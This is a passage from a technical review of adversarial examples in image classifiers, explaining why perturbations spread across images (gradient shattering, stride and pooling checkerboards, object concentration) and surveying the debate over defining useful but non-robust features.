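This correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks (ResNets). They have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and they usually rescale the activations with batch normalisation. With both, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues predicted a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7 for a 100-layer residual network, depending on how strongly each layer is scaled, while a plain network of the same depth has practically none.

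"The Shattered Gradients Problem" first plots the gradients of networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced points. The gradient changed gradually, like Brownian motion, in a network with one hidden layer, but jumped about like white noise in one with 24 layers. The paper then compares gradients for batches of CIFAR-10 images in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers. As depth increased, the structure the gradients shared disappeared much faster in the networks without skip connections.

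This result concerns gradients at different images, not neighbouring pixels within one gradient, so it does not directly explain grainy perturbations. It also applies before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training proceeds. The result might extend to neighbouring pixels, because a convolutional network applies the same filters to every patch, and two adjacent patches are like two slightly different inputs. But the result assumes that only a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, which may not hold for adjacent patches because they share most of their pixels.

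Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) provide more direct evidence from trained networks. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, they averaged 2,700 perturbations per image, computed on 270 ImageNet networks with ten noisy copies of the image for each. The background noise shrank and the outline of the object became visible. Averaging would have preserved the noise if it were the same every time, so much of it must vary between networks or between noisy copies of the same image. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

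### How strides and pooling leave checkerboards

Some of the noise is regular because convolutional networks shrink the image, often by moving a filter two pixels at a time instead of one (a stride of 2). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with a 16-by-16 image of ones and a 2-by-2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1. With a stride of 2, the windows don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed outputs is therefore −1 at one pixel in every 2-by-2 block and 1 at the other three, which makes a grid that repeats every two pixels. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights and have the same gradient, 2.

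*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) relates this to a known problem in networks that generate images. These networks enlarge images with transposed convolution, which tends to produce checkerboard patterns. Backpropagation through a strided convolution performs the same operation.

The extreme case is a single-pixel filter with a stride of 2, which skips three quarters of the positions. According to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023), ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such filters, and these filters pass gradient to only the remaining quarter of the positions. The skipped positions are in an internal layer, and earlier filters spread the gradient over neighbouring pixels, so the gradient at the image is uneven rather than zero at many pixels.

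Max-pooling has a similar effect. It keeps only the largest value in each block, so backpropagation sends the block's whole gradient to that one position, while average pooling divides it equally. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the fine-grained variation in a ResNet-50's gradient at each layer and found that it jumped at every max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so the jumps come from the architecture, not training. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the variation.

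The choice of pooling also affects robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicted that average pooling would shrink the input gradient, while strides would not. When they trained 20 networks of each type, the networks with average pooling were more robust than those with strides or max-pooling. Their theory only partly explains this result, because training made the gradients of the average-pooling networks about ten times as large as they had predicted.

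Checkerboards also appear in the perturbations. Menn and colleagues used one network to compute perturbations for 1,000 noisy copies of an image, then added them up. The sum showed a faint checkerboard, which became clearer with stronger noise. *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (2020) reports similar patterns under different types of attack and suggests that they depend on the architecture, because the gradient in every attack passes back through the same layers.

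A network doesn't need the checkerboard to classify well. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first of the strided convolutions in a ResNet-50 with smoother layers trained to imitate them. ImageNet accuracy went from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the hidden layers' gradients had less checkerboard noise. Muzellec and colleagues go further and call the fine-grained part of the gradient uninformative, since removing it hardly affected how well the gradient predicted the network's response to small changes. That may be fair when the goal is to explain a prediction. But an attacker chooses the change that matches the gradient, including the checkerboard, and a pixel multiplied by a larger weight has more influence on the score.

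### How the perturbation divides between object and background

A gradient that is non-zero everywhere can still be much larger on the object. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) compared two attacks on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. These were FGSM and the original method of Szegedy and colleagues, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. FGSM noise spread over the whole image, as its formula requires, while perturbations from the original method were concentrated on the object.

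Luo and colleagues tested which part of a perturbation lowers accuracy, using the hand-drawn boxes around objects in ImageNet. They computed a perturbation for the whole image, then applied only the part inside the box or only the part outside it. On AlexNet, the inside part lowered accuracy in much the same way as the complete perturbation. Accuracy stayed about 40 percentage points higher with the outside part alone. They suggest that the ReLU units explain this. Where its units are active, a network responds in proportion to a small change, while inactive units still output zero.

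The networks are old, and a box only roughly outlines an object. In the 1,000 photographs used by *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), the object filled only about 58% of its box, so much of the "object" part of a perturbation may lie on the background next to the object. The background part was also not optimised to work alone. An attacker who optimises only the background can do much better, as LaVAN did with visible noise. Still, the result suggests that most of the effect of an ordinary small perturbation comes from the object and the area around it, even though the noise covers the whole image.

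### Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses one linear layer to turn each patch into a list of numbers. Attention layers then mix information between all the patches. The linear layer is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width, so the gradient is still a weighted sum of copies of its filters, but the copies don't overlap. Every patch uses the same filters, and the weights change abruptly at patch edges. Attention connects every patch to the output, so background patches generally have a non-zero gradient too.

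The expected breaks are visible in perturbations. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compares PGD perturbations of ViTs and ResNets that change each value by at most one brightness level. The ViT patterns lined up with the patch boundaries, while the ResNet patterns were less coherent. For both, the changes were largest around the foreground objects. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports the same concentration on the main object, a goose in one picture and a dog in another. These observations were made by eye from example images, so they don't establish what share of the perturbation falls on the background.

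ViT and ResNet perturbations are concentrated in the same places, but they have little effect on the other type of network. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, ViT perturbations lowered the accuracy of ResNets by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, and ResNet perturbations lowered the accuracy of ViTs by 0.2 to 0.6. We should expect little transfer with a budget this small, but the result fits the idea that the architecture shapes much of the pattern.

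Which type of network has the noisier gradient is less clear. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) measured how much the average length of the input gradient varies between batches of CIFAR-10 images. The variation was 0.345 for a ViT, 0.268 for DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18, and the paper concludes that the ViT has noisier local gradients. But a gradient's length can vary from batch to batch without the gradient being grainy within an image. Muzellec and colleagues found that smoothing the gradient improved explanations less for a ViT than for convolutional networks, and they suspect that a different mechanism is at work in the ViT.

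### Penalising changes inside the network

In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2021) considered two explanations for why perturbations don't stay on the object. The first, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that tiny changes to many pixels add up. The second is exploding gradients, in which a small change grows as it passes through the layers because each layer multiplies it by another set of weights. If the attack exploits this growth, preventing the growth should change the perturbation.

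They therefore searched for the perturbed image x′ that minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σₗ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label, so it becomes negative when the label changes. The first term pushes M towards a target T, which was set to −2. The middle term, which is new, penalizes changes in the network's internal response by adding up the squared changes in the activations Cₗ over a chosen set of layers l. The last term keeps the perturbation's L2 norm small. In the main experiments, λ′ was 10,000 and λ was 1.

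The attacked network was VGG-19 with batch normalisation. In a representative picture, the ordinary perturbation was scattered, and the perturbations became more compact and better centred on the object as the penalty extended from the first two ReLU layers to the first four, six and twelve.

To measure this over many images, Elliott and colleagues blurred the squared changes, kept the values above a threshold and drew a box around the largest connected region. They counted the box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The localisation error is the share of images where the box was incorrect. They varied which layers they penalised, using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

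| ReLU layers with a penalty | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.526 |
| First four | 0.483 |
| First eight | 0.444 |
| First fourteen | 0.456 |
| Fifth to ninth | 0.425 |
| Eighth only | 0.437 |
| Fourteenth only | 0.574 |

Adding higher layers reduced the error up to about the eighth layer, after which it stayed between 0.44 and 0.46. In a second version, which multiplies the perturbation by the input gradient before drawing the box, the error kept falling, from 0.487 with the first layer to 0.402 with all fourteen.

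The overall gain was moderate. On 2,000 images, with the best threshold for each method, the error was 0.46 without the penalty, 0.43 with it, and 0.41 for the version multiplied by the gradient. Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method for showing which regions influenced a prediction, had an error of 0.48, so an ordinary L2 perturbation, once blurred, located the object about as well. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that such a perturbation is concentrated on the object, even if it changes every pixel.

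Two further tests support the same conclusion. In the first, the most strongly changed point lay on the object in 81.2% of cases without the penalty and 85.1% with it, compared with 69.6% for always choosing the centre of the image. In the second, Elliott and colleagues greyed out the most strongly changed pixels first, and the network's score for the class fell faster when they had used the penalty to choose the pixels.

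### Whether amplification explains the spread

In a linear approximation, the perturbation follows the input gradient when there is no penalty. If a unit change to the image in some direction changes the penalised activations by s, the penalty divides the perturbation's component in that direction by a factor proportional to λ + λ′s². With the values above, λ + λ′s² is 2 for s = 0.01 and 101 for s = 0.1, so the penalty suppresses a direction about fifty times as much when its effect on the activations is ten times as large.

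If the network amplified all directions equally, the penalty would not change the shape of the perturbation. The shape did change, which suggests that the scattered part lies mostly in directions the network amplifies strongly. The experiment supports Elliott and colleagues to this extent.

It gives less support to the idea that growth with depth causes the spread. If total growth were the cause, a penalty on a late layer should work best, because the change has had the most layers to grow through. But penalizing the fourteenth layer alone gave the worst result in the table, while penalizing the eighth alone worked slightly better than penalizing the first eight together. The late layers may be a special case, since an attack has to change them to change the label, but the middle layers seem to matter for some reason other than accumulated growth.

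A change to the background alters many nearby activations, and the penalty applies to all of them, though most have little influence on the score. A change to the object also alters activations, but it affects the score more for the same penalty. This may be why the perturbation moves onto the object, and it would happen even in a network where changes don't grow from layer to layer.

Another possible explanation is that the penalty suppresses the fine checkerboard pattern that VGG-19's max-pooling adds to the gradient. Repeating the experiment on a network with average pooling would help distinguish this explanation from amplification.

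*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) followed perturbations through a trained ViT and found them subtle in the early layers and much stronger in the later ones. This growth helps explain why such small changes are enough to alter the label. It doesn't determine where in the image the changes fall, because the later layers can amplify a change on the dog as well as one on the lawn.

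Elliott and colleagues conclude that both explanations are partly correct. Even with the penalty, their perturbations were imperceptible and changed the label by slightly altering many pixels, as the accumulation argument predicts.

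## What a non-robust feature is, and when flipping one requires changing many pixels

The norm and the network's gradient can explain why a perturbation covers the whole image, but not whether it changes anything that distinguishes one class from another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that perturbations do change such features. They proposed that networks learn non-robust features because these predict the label well, and that attacks succeed by reversing them.

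### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for classification with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. They shift and rescale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. The left side, an average over the data, measures how strongly the feature correlates with the label.
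- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. Δ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and the attacker chooses the worst one for each image.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

The left side of the second formula is the feature's robust usefulness. It must be negative for a non-robust feature, so the attacker must be able to reverse the correlation, not just weaken it. A feature whose correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.1 under attack is still robust. A feature can be robust under a small perturbation budget and non-robust under a larger one.

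In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total as its predicted label. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any feature that correlates with the label, robust or not. Adversarial training discourages the classifier from using features that the attacker can reverse. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues take the features to be the outputs of the penultimate layer, because the last layer is a linear classifier.

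The definitions do not restrict how many pixels a feature depends on, or how many an attacker has to change to flip it.

### Robust usefulness of a linear feature

For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived an exact formula. Let a be the list of weights and σ the standard deviation of a·x over the data, and suppose that a·x is zero on average. Then the feature is f(x) = a·x/σ, and

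robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖\* / σ

The first term is the correlation with the label. In the second, ‖a‖\* is the dual norm of the weights a, so under an L-infinity budget, for example, it is the L1 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pair the norms the same way for gradients.

The formula is exact because the attacker can shift a linear sum towards the wrong class by ε·‖a‖\* on every image. Dividing by σ expresses this shift in standard deviations of the feature. Since the correlation can't exceed 1, a linear feature has negative robust usefulness whenever the attacker can move it by more than one standard deviation.

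Goh applied the formula to distinguishing trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, with an L2 attacker. His features were the singular vectors of the data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The fine-grained directions were less robust than the coarse ones, but also less useful. No feature was clearly both useful and non-robust, so he had to build such features by combining others.

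### Many weak signals that add up to a strong one

One of Goh's two constructions adds up all the directions below a certain level of robustness, with signs chosen so that each direction correlates positively with the label. The idea comes from a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

In the model, an input has d + 1 coordinates, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates comes independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

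If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses one weak coordinate is right 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has the same mean, ηy, but a standard deviation of only 1/√d = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the correct label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the first coordinate.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06 towards the wrong class. This moves each coordinate's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, where positive values favour the correct class, and the accuracy of classifying by their average drops to 0.13%.

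Goh's formula leads to the same conclusion. Over both classes together, the average has a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.01²), or about 0.0316, and its correlation with the label is 0.03/0.0316, or 0.95. Its weights are all 1/10,000, so their L1 norm is 1 and the attacker's term is 0.06/0.0316, or 1.90. The robust usefulness is 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95, so the attack completely reverses the correlation. The first coordinate's robust usefulness is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84. With a budget of 0.02, the average's would be 0.32, so it too would count as robust.

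Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack applies to every classifier in this model. If a classifier misclassifies at most a share κ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack with a budget of 2η or more is at most κ·p/(1 − p), or 19κ for p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

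To see why, suppose the label is +1 and the attacker makes the weak coordinates look like those of class −1. The first coordinate usually still equals +1. The same combination occurs without any attack in the 5% of class −1 inputs whose first coordinate is misleading. An accurate classifier must predict −1 for those inputs, so it also predicts −1 under attack.

They also showed that ordinary training leads to the fragile solution. When η is slightly larger, at least 4/√d, ordinary training of a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) gives more than 99% accuracy without an attack but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives a classifier that is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Perturbations that reverse the weak correlations also transfer to classifiers trained on separate samples, because those correlations belong to the data distribution.

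Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. Training an ordinary classifier on only the better-correlated features made it robust without adversarial training, and adding weaker features raised accuracy but reduced robustness. They caution that, with limited training data, such brittle features could also arise from noise.

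### How many coordinates the attacker has to change

The attack shifts the mean of the average, and each coordinate contributes one ten-thousandth of that mean. The table gives the accuracy of the average when the attacker changes only some of the weak coordinates.

| Coordinates changed | Change to each | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 99.87% |
| 100 (1%) | 0.06 | 99.84% |
| 2,500 (25%) | 0.06 | 93.3% |
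| 5,000 (50%) | 0.06 | 50% |
| 10,000 (100%) | 0.06 | 0.13% |
| 100 (1%) | 3 | 50% |
| 100 (1%) | 6 | 0.13% |

If each change is capped at 0.06, the attacker has to change more than half of the coordinates to push accuracy below 50%. In general, the share of coordinates changed must exceed η/ε, where η is the strength of the signal in each coordinate and ε is the largest change allowed. A cap of 0.3 would lower this threshold to a tenth, and with a cap below 0.03 the attacker could not push accuracy below 50% at all.

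An attacker who may change only 1% of the coordinates must shift each of them by 6 for the full reversal. That is six standard deviations of an ordinary coordinate, so the changed values would stand out. Both full reversals have an L1 norm of 600, but the dense one has an L2 norm of 6 and the sparse one has an L2 norm of 60. An L1 budget therefore favors neither, while a tight L2 or L-infinity budget forces a dense perturbation.

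These figures depend on the weak coordinates being independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, which makes averaging less effective. If the 10,000 coordinates consisted of 2,500 different values, each copied four times, the average would be right only 93.3% of the time.

### Why spread and non-robustness can come apart

A single pixel can also be a non-robust feature. Suppose one corner pixel in a set of greyscale photographs is always 130 for dogs and 124 for cats, and the two classes are equally common. The pixel predicts the label perfectly and has a standard deviation of 3. Under an L-infinity budget of 8 steps, its robust usefulness is 1 − 8/3, or about −1.67. An attacker can reverse this feature by changing only that pixel, by 6 steps.

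The corner pixel is fragile because its value varies so little. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, each coordinate varies a lot, and the average is fragile because the attacker can push all the coordinates in the same direction. Goh's formula covers both cases, since its second term grows when the dual norm is large or when σ is small. Under an L-infinity budget, spreading the weights over more pixels raises the dual norm if their L2 length stays the same. Under an L2 budget, the dual norm is that length, so spreading the weights doesn't change the second term unless it changes σ.

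A perturbation can also cover the image without reversing any useful feature. An untrained network has random weights and no learned features, yet a gradient-sign attack on it still changes nearly every pixel. Several theoretical papers cited in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) prove that networks with random weights have adversarial examples. These perturbations work because of the particular random weights of the network being attacked.

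Even when a network relies on a non-robust feature, the perturbation can cover far more of the image than the feature does. If a network relied mainly on the corner pixel but gave every other pixel a tiny random weight, an FGSM perturbation would look like noise over the whole image.

We would expect dense noise on a photograph if the network relied on many weak signals, but we would also expect it from an L-infinity attack on almost any network. To find out whether a perturbation contains useful features, researchers have to test what other classifiers can learn from it.

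### When the attacker and the data measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model in which the data vary more in some directions than in others. Images of class y come from a normal distribution with mean yμ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes this variation. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable. It then predicts the class of an image x as the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When the coordinates are independent, the weight on each is its mean divided by its variance.

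Suppose a classifier uses two independent coordinates. The first has a mean of 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can move the second coordinate from one class mean to the other, which lowers accuracy to 9%. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would be right 84% of the time without an attack, and an attack with the same budget would hardly lower its accuracy.

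A step of 0.2 counts the same toward the attacker's limit in either coordinate, but it is a fifth of a standard deviation in the first and four standard deviations in the second. The classifier's decision depends on distance scaled by the spread of the data, called the Mahalanobis distance. Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the mismatch between this distance and the one used to limit the attacker.

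Their Theorem 1 quantifies this for an attacker who pays a penalty of C times the squared length of the perturbation. (The printed statement omits the square, but the proof uses it.) Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the loss by

tr[ ( I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d

Here I is the identity matrix, d is the number of dimensions, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If sᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction of Σ, that direction adds (C·sᵢ / (C·sᵢ − 1))² − 1. This term is close to zero when sᵢ is large and grows without limit as sᵢ falls towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the loss rises least when all directions have the same variance.

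With two dimensions, a total variance of 2 and C = 4, the increase is 1.56 when the variances are equal. When they are 1.6 and 0.4, the increase is 6.52, and 6.11 of that comes from the direction with variance 0.4.

The loss in this theorem measures how well the fitted distribution accounts for an image, not how often the classifier is wrong. The class means don't appear in the formula, so perturbing an image along a narrow direction raises the loss just as much whether the two classes are identical or separated along it. The theorem therefore identifies directions in which the model is sensitive, but a direction is a useful feature only if the class means also differ along it, as they do in the two-coordinate example.

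Theorem 1 also doesn't cover the fragility that Tsipras and colleagues described. Their weak coordinates all have a variance of 1 within each class, which is the least vulnerable case under the theorem. The shift of 0.06 per coordinate is small in the L-infinity norm, but its L2 length is 6, the full distance between the class means in those coordinates.

A second theorem describes the effect of adversarial training with a small L2 budget. The estimated mean stays correct, while the estimated covariance becomes

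½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( Σ/λ + Σ²/4 )

where 1/λ grows with the budget. In the two-coordinate example, setting 1/λ to 0.01 raises the second variance from 0.0025 to 0.0164 but the first only from 1 to 1.02. The classifier then relies much less on the second coordinate. Its ordinary accuracy falls from 98.7% to 93.9%, and its accuracy under an attack of length 0.2 rises from 9% to about 64%. The change also brings its gradient closer to the line between the class means.

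### A robust feature mixed with a useless one

Goh's other construction shows a gap in the definition. He combined a robust, useful feature with one that was neither, and the combination counted as useful but non-robust.

For example, let the first coordinate of an input, x₁, equal the label, +1 or −1, and let the second, x₂, be random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature x₁ + 50x₂ has a standard deviation of 1.118 and a correlation of 0.89 with the label. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the attacker's term is 0.1 × 51/1.118, or 4.56, so the robust usefulness is about −3.67. Yet all the predictive information is in x₁, which alone has a robust usefulness of 0.9. The attacker reverses the combined feature mostly by changing x₂, which is unrelated to the label.

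This matters because Ilyas and colleagues want to show that perturbations change patterns that really help classify images. If networks relied on mixtures like this one, their features would meet the formal definition of useful and non-robust, but the perturbations would contain almost nothing predictive. Goh concluded that finding a definition that separates this case from a collection of weak but useful signals was still an open problem.

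In reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) agrees that the framework allows features that mix a useful part with a useless one, but argues that the team's experiments rule them out. The team had trained new classifiers on perturbed images labelled with the attack's target class. If the attack had changed only the useless part, the useful part would still have matched the original class. The new classifiers would then have learned to connect the useful part with the wrong label and done badly on ordinary test images, but they did better than that.

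The reply supports the claim that standard attacks change at least some useful patterns, but it doesn't fix the definition. Ilyas and colleagues write that their experiments support a stronger claim than the definitions can express. A feature that satisfies the formulas may still be a mixture of parts, so finding such a feature in a network doesn't show that the part an attacker changes is predictive.

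### Whether the definition is vacuous

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objected more broadly that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every data distribution has features that meet it. He also pointed out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data.

Any function counts as a feature, so it is easy to construct a non-robust feature that is as useful as a robust one. Take a robust feature f, and define a second feature that equals f when all pixel values are whole numbers and −f otherwise. Stored images contain only whole-number pixel values, so the two features agree on every stored image and are equally useful. But if an attacker can give the classifier fractional values, adding 0.5 to one pixel flips the sign of the second feature.

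The mixture has a closely related linear version. If a corner pixel is black in every image, we can add 50 times its value to a robust feature without changing the feature on any real image. An attacker can then flip the new feature by brightening the corner. Here the useless part doesn't vary at all across real images, so we couldn't detect it from the data.

The objection is correct if any function counts as a feature. Every dataset where something predicts the label then has useful, non-robust features, so their existence doesn't explain why networks are vulnerable. The objection is much weaker against a claim about the features networks learn, since an ordinary network is unlikely to learn to check for fractional pixel values.

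Engstrom and colleagues responded to Nakkiran's experiments but not to this criticism. They did note in their general clarifications that data can contain predictive, non-robust functions that not every model learns, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn them.

### Later definitions

One way to answer the objection that the definition is vacuous is to limit which functions count as features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) both treat each unit in a network's penultimate layer as a feature. Researchers can then measure whether a particular network has non-robust features. But the result depends on the network as well as the data, and a single unit can still mix a useful signal with a useless one.

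Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, defined features using the neural tangent kernel, so the features do not depend on the weights of one trained network. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one image would change a network's output on another. For an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps, the kernel stays fixed, and together with the training data it determines the final prediction. Tsilivis and Kempe split this prediction into a sum of functions, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and called each function a feature.

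Tsilivis and Kempe also replaced correlation with accuracy. They call a feature useful if it predicts the label better than always guessing the most common class, and non-robust if its accuracy under attack is at or near zero. This definition of non-robust is stricter than the original one from Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose a feature takes only the values +1 and −1, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 30% under attack. Tsilivis and Kempe would call it robust, but its correlation with the label under attack would be −0.4, which makes it non-robust under the original definition.

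Even by this stricter standard, Tsilivis and Kempe found many useful, non-robust features among the first 100 for distinguishing cars from planes in CIFAR-10. These looked random to human observers. The features with the largest eigenvalues, which wide networks learn first, tended to be robust. The result answers Nakkiran's objection for these networks, because the architecture and the training images fix the list of features in advance. It doesn't answer Goh's objection, since a function on the list could still be a mixture. The networks are also simpler than those in common use.

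*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) defines non-robust features by comparing whole distributions instead of averages. An input coordinate is non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can make its distribution in one class nearly match its distribution in the other. This definition covers cases that correlation misses. For example, a coordinate might always be 0 in one class and be either 10 or −10, with equal probability, in the other. Its correlation with the label is zero, but it separates the classes perfectly, and a small budget can't make the two distributions match. However, the definition applies to single coordinates, and a single pixel is rarely an interesting feature of a photograph.

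*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test of usefulness. A feature must help under ordinary classification and under three training methods that learn from images without labels. Its score is its worst result across the four methods, relative to training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.79 and non-robust ones 0.31. This test measures how widely useful a feature is, which is a separate issue from Goh's objection about which part of a feature the attacker changes.

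Some later work makes density part of the definition of a non-robust feature. In Li and Li's model, an image consists of patches, and each class has one robust and one non-robust feature. Every patch contains one of these features plus random noise. The features are at right angles to each other, so a mixture can't count as a feature. Li and Li assume that robust features are strong but appear in few patches, like a cat's ears, while non-robust features are weak but appear in many, like fine texture. They prove that ordinary training makes a two-layer convolutional network learn mainly the non-robust features, and that adversarial training suppresses them.

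The proofs assume that the sum over all patches of the cubed feature strengths is much larger for non-robust features than for robust ones. This is a demanding assumption, because if the robust feature is ten times as strong in a patch, there must be far more than 1,000 patches with a non-robust feature for each patch with a robust one. Li and Li chose this condition to simplify the mathematics and did not measure it in photographs.

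*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) builds on the same description. A small network had to compress 100 input values into 20 and then reconstruct the original 100. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the inputs by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network stopped representing exactly those 70. The experiment shows that adversarial training can make a network discard weak signals. We can't infer from this whether the non-robust features of photographs are weak and numerous, because Elimadi built both properties into the data, and the network had no class labels to predict.

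## Fine-grained patterns in images as candidate non-robust features

Researchers looking for non-robust features in real photographs have mostly studied fine detail, such as texture and faint grain, which people barely notice but a network can measure. They can separate this detail from the rest of an image by spatial frequency.

### Stripes and the Fourier transform

The spatial frequency of a striped pattern is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. In an image 32 pixels wide, stripes can repeat at most 16 times, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. Smooth areas such as sky consist mainly of low frequencies, while fur, sharp edges and noise also contain high ones.

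The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns. For a single row of N pixels with values x(0) to x(N−1), the component with u cycles per row is

F(u) = Σₘ x(m) · e^(−2πi·u·m/N)

F(u) is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the stripes, and its angle, the phase, gives their position. For a whole image, the sum runs over rows and columns, and the stripes can point in any direction. The transform is reversible, so researchers can delete some frequencies and rebuild the image from the others. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail.

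Suppose a row of 32 pixels repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0. The pattern has 8 cycles, and all its energy (the squared strength) is at that frequency. If we keep the pattern in 8 neighbouring pixels and set the other 24 to zero, only a quarter of the shortened pattern's energy is at 8 cycles, and most of the rest is at frequencies from 5 to 11 cycles. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, any pattern must extend over many pixels to stay within a narrow band of frequencies.

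Sensitivity to a narrow band of frequencies could also explain why perturbations spread. If a network responded only to frequencies near 8 cycles, the best L2 perturbation would contain only those frequencies, so it would have to extend across the image. It would spread because the band is narrow, whether the frequencies are high or low. High-frequency noise in general doesn't have to cover the image. For example, changing a single pixel adds every frequency in equal strength, and if we then delete the lower half of the frequencies, three neighbouring pixels still hold about 90% of the remaining energy.

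### Classifying images by fine detail alone

Fine detail can be a useful feature only if it predicts the label. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by training and testing ResNet-50 networks on strongly filtered ImageNet images. With a high-pass filter, the remaining detail was nearly invisible, and they had to rescale the pixel values to display it. The network still classified more than 50% of these images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. With a strong low-pass filter, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

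A published comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues discussed the high-frequency result. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the result complements their conclusion that models rely on useful features even when people can't make sense of them. They added that any further family of such features would support their thesis.

The experiment shows that the detail is useful, but not that ordinary networks use it, since the networks in it had nothing else to learn from. Yin and colleagues also tested the sensitivity of ordinary networks by adding one striped pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images. A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. However, the added patterns had an L2 norm of 4, eight times the usual attack budget, and a network can be sensitive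 to a pattern without using it as evidence for a class. The standard network was sensitive to a wide range of frequencies rather than a narrow band, which also suggests that the uncertainty principle explains little of the perturbations' spread across the image.

In Goh's linear truck-and-frog task, the high-frequency directions, which capture fine detail, were both less robust and less useful than the low-frequency ones. They are less robust because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, and so vary little along high-frequency directions.

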